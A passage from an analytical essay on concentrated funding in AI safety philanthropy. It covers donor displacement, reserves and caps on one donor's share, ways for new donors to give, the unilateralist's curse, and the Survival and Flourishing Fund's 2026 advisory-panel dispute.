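One could object that this correction is minor, because the main donor can spend displaced money on its next project. As long as d is between 0 and 1 and the project a gift funds is at least as good as that next one, the gift is worth at least m, which depends mainly on how much money the cause has. A cause with a twentieth of the funding could therefore be the better choice even if every gift to it displaced another.

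The objection was strong when climate received at least 20 times as much funding as AI safety, because a correction of 2 to 5 times could not have closed that gap. It is weaker for 2026, when the ratio is 6 to 10 for all private giving and about 3 for climate foundations alone, so the correction may be as large as the gap. If the two causes were equally important and tractable, and the value of a dollar fell in proportion to funding, a climate project would have to be about three times as good as a typical marginal climate grant to match a fully displaced AI safety gift on the foundation ratio, and 6 to 10 times as good on the ratio for all private giving.

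Totals are still the right starting point for choosing between causes, since donors can rarely estimate d for a whole field. A donor considering a particular project will find it more useful to ask the group running it which funders it has approached, what they said, and what it would do without the gift. If Coefficient turned the project down because of a rule, the donor can set d near 0 and judge the work on its merits. If Coefficient is still considering it, waiting a month for the decision may do the group very little harm.

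## Choosing how to broaden the donor base

Savings and long grants can keep a grantee that depends on one donor running for a while, but only other donors can permanently replace the money. A new donor adds most when the people choosing its grants judge independently of the main donor's advisers. With more donors and more independent grantmakers, however, grantees spend more time raising money, and harmful projects find a backer more easily.

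### Whether charities with varied income are safer

Research on charities in general mildly supports diversifying income. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Hung and Hager, 2019) combined 296 results from 40 studies and found a small positive association between more varied income and financial health.

Non-profits may face a trade-off between steady revenue and growth. Carroll and Stater (2009) found that American non-profits with a more even mix of income had steadier revenue. Chikoto and Neely (2014) found that those with concentrated income built up their finances faster.

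The best-known evidence for concentration is *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007), by Foster and Fine. They found that only 144 of the more than 200,000 American non-profits founded since 1970 had reached $50 million in yearly revenue. Most of those 144 had grown by relying on one type of funding, such as government contracts. However, the study left out charities that relied on one type of funding and failed, so it doesn't show whether a small group should take the same approach.

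These studies provide little guidance for a group that depends on one foundation. They mostly compare types of income, such as donations, fees and government grants, rather than individual donors. A charity with ten thousand small donors and one with a single billionaire donor would look equally concentrated if both got all their income from donations. Healthy charities may also attract more kinds of funding, which would produce the same association even if the variety didn't help them.

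### Reserves, long grants and a limit on one donor's share

Suppose a group spends $2 million a year and has $1 million in the bank, enough for six months. If its main donor leaves and it cuts nothing, the reserve only has to replace that donor's money:

| Main donor's share of the budget | Yearly loss | How long the reserve fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.6 million | 7.5 months |
| 50% | $1.0 million | 12 months |
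| 40% | $0.8 million | 15 months |

At an 80 per cent share, the group could also get its twelve months by adding $600,000 to its reserve. That is much easier than cutting the donor's share to 50 per cent, which takes $600,000 of new money from other donors every year. But the reserve will run out if the group keeps drawing on it, while the other donors may keep giving. A large balance can also make a group look less needy to the next funder.

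Multi-year grants protect a group when a donor changes plans, but not when the donor goes bankrupt, as happened to the FTX Future Fund's grantees. They can also end all at once. The Science Based Targets initiative got through the end of a three-year grant partly because it had income from fees and savings. A group with two large donors should try to have their grants end in different years.

The third protection is a cap on the share of the budget that any one donor may supply. It is the only one of the three that brings in other donors, but it is also the hardest to keep.

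### How a cap works as a match

If outside donors give X and the main donor gives M, a cap of c means that M can be at most c × (M + X). Rearranging gives:

M ≤ X × c ÷ (1 − c)

Each outside dollar therefore lets the main donor add up to c ÷ (1 − c) dollars. When an outside donor leaves, the main donor has to cut back too.

| Cap | Main donor's money unlocked by $1 | Budget lost when $1 of outside money leaves |
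|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.67 | $1.67 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 60% | $1.50 | $2.50 |

Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal 1:1 matches to get grantees to look for other donors.

The match works only if the main donor wants to give more, the grantee can use more, and the main donor has reached a cap on its giving. If the main donor is well below the cap, the cap isn't limiting what it gives. An outside donor can check all three conditions by asking the group for its current budget, the main donor's share of that budget, and what the group would do with twice the gift.

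A cap on one donor's share of a grantee's budget could work for one group but shrink the field if everyone adopted it. In 2025 funders other than Coefficient gave AI safety $157 million. If every grantee had capped Coefficient's share of its budget at half, Coefficient could have placed at most $157 million of the $409 million it gave. Under the plans for 2026, the same cap would limit Moskovitz and Tuna to $818 million of their $1.03 billion, or to $318 million if several other funders miss their targets. A cap that starts at 80 per cent and falls over a few years would cut less funding while other donors arrive.

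Funders can also offer part of a grant as a match for outside donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes pledges, introduced in 2025, to match outside donations at a set rate, such as 2-to-1, up to a limit. The fund reports that in 2026 it gave METR, which tests AI systems' abilities, $775,000 outright and pledged up to $1.43 million more in matching funds. If the rate were $2 for each outside dollar, METR would have to raise about $713,000 to receive the full pledge.

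The rates may not be well chosen. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the fund's 2026 recommenders, says the organisers explained the details of matching only at the very end. The writer expected that several recommenders had left the settings at their defaults.

### Who the money comes from in policy work

Conservative and European policy groups benefit from funders who share their politics or region, so a cap measured only in dollars addresses just part of their problem.

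Passing money through another organisation does little to help if the donor's name stays public. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, received $254,000 from Tallinn and $785,000 from Moskovitz in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. The fund publishes both names next to the amounts, so a sceptical congressional aide could quickly find Moskovitz's contribution.

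By contrast, Tallinn is the only funder listed for the French Center for AI Safety and for the Simon Institute, which works on international governance. He is Estonian, so both can say that this money comes from a European donor.

### Ways for a new donor to give

| Route | Speed | Cost | Expertise | Independence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a large adviser | Quick to start | Little of the donor's time, but a high minimum gift | Deep | Little |
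| Join a pooled fund | Quick to start, then depends on the manager | Running costs, and loss of control over each grant | Depends on the manager | Some, if the manager is new to the field |
| Give budgets to several grantmakers | Days to months | Fees, and time spent choosing them | Uneven | Most |
| Hire staff | Slow to start | Salaries | Shallow at first | A lot, if the staff come from outside the usual circle |

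Donors can give through a **large adviser** such as Coefficient or Longview. Coefficient builds a portfolio for each donor every quarter or year, and asks for at least $250,000 a year. Longview looks to advise donors who give $1 million a year, though its private funds are open to donors giving $100,000 or more, according to Manifund. This route suits someone who has money to give now and no view about which groups are good. Money given this way replaces some of the main donor's funding if that donor leaves, but it repeats the adviser's mistakes.

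A donor can draw on Coefficient's knowledge and still fund work that Good Ventures doesn't by asking Coefficient which projects Good Ventures declined and why. Coefficient also introduces donors to pooled funds that it does not run, including Longview's and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

Among pooled funds for AI safety, the Transformative AI Fund takes donations from the public and aims to answer applicants within six to eight weeks, while Astralis accepts donors who meet its gift policy. Choosing a pooled fund is mostly a matter of choosing its manager, since even a fund with a dozen donors has only one team assessing grants. Climate donors face the same choice with ClimateWorks, where pooling gives them access to local knowledge but leaves them relying on the judgement of a single staff.

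A funder can spread its money across several grantmakers. Lightcone Commons lets a funder read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money. The funder can then divide money among the evaluators, simulate where it would go, and leave if the result looks wrong. Fees add 5 per cent to the grants, 3 for the platform and 2 for the evaluators, with reductions for very large funders. Manifund is simpler. A donor gives money to individual regrantors, who make their own decisions in public.

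Lightcone Commons was built partly to address each donor's incentive to wait for someone else to pay. When two funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in the round. If one gives $9 million and the other $1 million, a $500,000 project costs them $450,000 and $50,000. This is fair to the small donor, but the project still depends on the large one for 90 per cent of its funding, so splitting the cost does little to make the grantee more resilient.

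A donor giving $20 million a year would need two staff to match the ratios at existing AI safety funders. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety, or about $13 million of planned 2026 giving per person. The figure is about $11 million for Longview and about $10 million for Schmidt Sciences. Three or four staff would be safer, because Coefficient says it turns down good proposals for lack of staff.

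Hiring grantmakers can be cheaper than it sounds. On $20 million of grants, the standard fee at Lightcone Commons would be $1 million a year, which would pay for four grantmakers if each cost $250,000 with overheads. The bigger problem is that in their first year, new staff know few of the groups and may ask Coefficient what it thinks.

A donor who wants to try giving without staff can start with an open call. Anton Makiievskyi put $1 million into a first round at grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund. The round drew 581 applications and funded 33, at an average of about $30,000. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round, and another donor could have started with those.

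A donor giving less than about $1 million a year can probably add the most independence by splitting the money between two or three grantmakers who disagree. A donor giving more than perhaps $10 million a year can afford to hire at least one person to check the advisers' work, and should choose someone from outside the advisers' circle.

### The case for few donors

One large donor with good staff can decide faster than a large group of donors. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round runs once a year and takes five months from the application deadline to a decision, according to *SFF is very suboptimal*. A group that can't hire until it has a year's funding in hand may lose half a year waiting.

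Grantmaking with several decision-makers can be fast, at least for small grants. BlueDot decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average, and on career grants of up to $200,000 in twelve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, while the main round was still under way.

Expertise is harder to spread. Coefficient has 43 grant staff on its AI teams. The Survival and Flourishing Fund told its part-time recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. It asked them to spend one hour scoring their interest in about 150 to 200 applications, or about 18 to 24 seconds each, and then to form a view on at least 50. The recommender who wrote the critique spent far more than 30 hours and still read no application in full.

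The same recommender complained that nobody follows an applicant from one year to the next, and that recommenders lack information that professional grantmakers have. The recommender also thought they paid too little attention to how long a group's money would last and whether Good Ventures would have funded it anyway. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, disputed several details, saying that recommenders did divide the work and that a shorter application form would attract more careless applications. The recommender still thought that the fund did substantial good, and that the round's grants would produce over half the value a better system could get from the same money.

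Having more funders also means more paperwork for grantees. If each funder required 40 hours of applications and reports a year, a group with ten funders would spend 400 hours on them, about a fifth of one person's working year. That much work hardly matters to an organisation of fifty people, but it can hurt a group of three. Shared applications reduce the work. Lightcone Commons imports them from Manifund and others, and its evaluators can recommend a group that never applied.

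### The unilateralist's curse

More donors also mean more chances for someone to fund a mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed situations where any member of a group can act alone and the consequences fall on everyone. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and one does so even though the other nineteen judge it unwise.

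The problem arises even if everyone means well. Each donor estimates a project's value with some error, and the project goes ahead if the highest estimate is favourable. The highest estimate tends to rise with the number of donors. If each donor has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly backing a harmful project, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n donors backs it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is about 10 per cent for two donors and 40 per cent for ten.

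This matters only for projects that can do harm, such as a campaign that turns a political party against the cause or safety research that also helps companies build more dangerous systems. A project that is merely ineffective wastes one donor's money but leaves other donors no worse off.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position act more as the group would. They can share their evidence before acting, take a vote, or defer to one member. But any rule that stops harmful projects also stops some good ones. The table below assumes ten funders, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly backing a harmful project and a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good one.

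| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can back it | 40% | almost never |
| At least two must agree | 9% | almost never |
| At least six must agree | almost never | 15% |
| Any one funder can veto it | almost never | 97% |

The benefits of asking for a second supporter appear to far outweigh the drawbacks here, but the trade-off is worse for unusual ideas. If each of the ten funders had only a 10 per cent chance of seeing the merit of a good project, at least one would back it 65 per cent of the time, but at least two would do so only 26 per cent of the time. Because unusual projects are the main reason for wanting several funders, asking for a second supporter is best kept for when somebody has described a specific and serious harm.

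### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 dispute

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund tried to restrain its recommenders and handled it badly. Its process lets a single enthusiastic recommender get a project funded. But Survival and Flourishing Corp holds itself responsible for the effects of the grants it arranges, and can decline any grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits.

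That spring and summer the fund also tested eligibility rules, including some meant to limit the share of money going to advocacy. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the round's recommenders, describes the rules as confusing and says they wasted evaluators' time and left applicants uncertain. Another recommender from the round agreed in the comments, adding that the fund had suggested waiting for its final policy in September before writing about the most worrying issue.

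The company asked outside organisations for help with the disputed cases. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the members reviewed 30–35 proposals, roughly one in six in the round, and gave a positive or negative opinion on each or abstained. Recommenders were initially told that the panel would vote and could veto grants. The company later said that this was a miscommunication and that the opinions had never been binding. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the miscommunication.

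A panel that gives opinions has a very different effect from one with a veto. Opinions add information, and a recommender who still believes in a project can argue back, whereas a veto moves the process towards the bottom row of the table.

Even as an advisory body, the panel has weaknesses. All of its four named members except the Center for Human-Compatible AI appear in the fund's list of 2026 grants. FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation were therefore commenting on other groups in a round from which they also received money. That does not show that anyone was unfair. But recommenders typically learn only the number of positive and negative opinions, while each organisation's answers go to the company's staff and the funders, so a recommender can't tell whether a negative opinion came from a rival or what harm the organisation was worried about.

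The restraint did not exclude advocacy groups. PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI systems, received about $1.5 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz together. The fund withdrew a recommendation in October because of a researcher's public statements, but an earlier quick grant to the same person had already gone out.

Critics of vetoes have a strong reply to the unilateralist's curse, which is that whoever holds the veto is likely to grow too cautious. The holder will usually find out eventually if a grant they allowed does harm, but will rarely learn what good a blocked project would have done. The company expects to decline more grants and consult the panel more often if AI makes the world more chaotic.

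It would be better to give recommenders the reasons for an objection, without naming the objectors, and to refuse a grant only when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse. A group that the company turns down can still apply to Lightcone Commons. This guards against an overcautious veto, but it is also how the unilateralist's curse works, because a harmful grant can go ahead if just one funder approves it. The second funder therefore needs to know why the first one refused.

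### Signs that broadening is only nominal

**The same original donor.** Now that Moskovitz helps to pay for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, they may add little independence. In 2026 he supplied most of the money for some of the groups that most needed another source:

| Grantee | From Tallinn, including matching pledges | From Moskovitz | Moskovitz's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $104,000 | $771,000 | 88% |
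| Epoch AI | $104,000 | $542,000 | 84% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $671,000 | $3,011,000 | 82% |

FAR.AI and Epoch AI already have multi-year grants from Coefficient worth tens of millions of dollars. Lightcone, by contrast, could not get money from Good Ventures, which had stopped accepting recommendations to fund it. The new route gave Lightcone funding, but the group again depends heavily on Moskovitz. A grantee that caps its reliance on any one donor should apply the cap to original donors, or the cap won't prevent this kind of dependence.

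A new family foundation that follows Coefficient's list of recommendations adds money and another donor, but it also misses anything Coefficient has overlooked. A grant programme can also move to a new organisation while its money still comes from the same source. In September 2026, for example, Coefficient handed its career grants to BlueDot, together with a grant to support them.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, Tallinn and Moskovitz chose from the same shortlist, so a group that failed to impress any of the recommenders had little chance with either of them. Of the 115 grants, 70 came from both donors and 45 from Tallinn alone. The two did weigh the projects differently. Dovetail, for example, got $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz.

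Some funders deliberately share a shortlist. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic run their call on middle powers together, with one short application and a decision within eight weeks. This is convenient for applicants, but it gives them one chance of funding rather than two. It is harder to notice when funders share judges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz among its recommenders in 2025, and both are now evaluators at Lightcone Commons.

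A grantee or donor can check for all three signs by asking a new funder whose money it is, who recommended its last ten grants, and which of those grants the field's main adviser had rejected or never seen. A funder that can't name any grant the adviser had rejected or never seen may still be worth having for its money, but it will not catch anything the main donor has missed.
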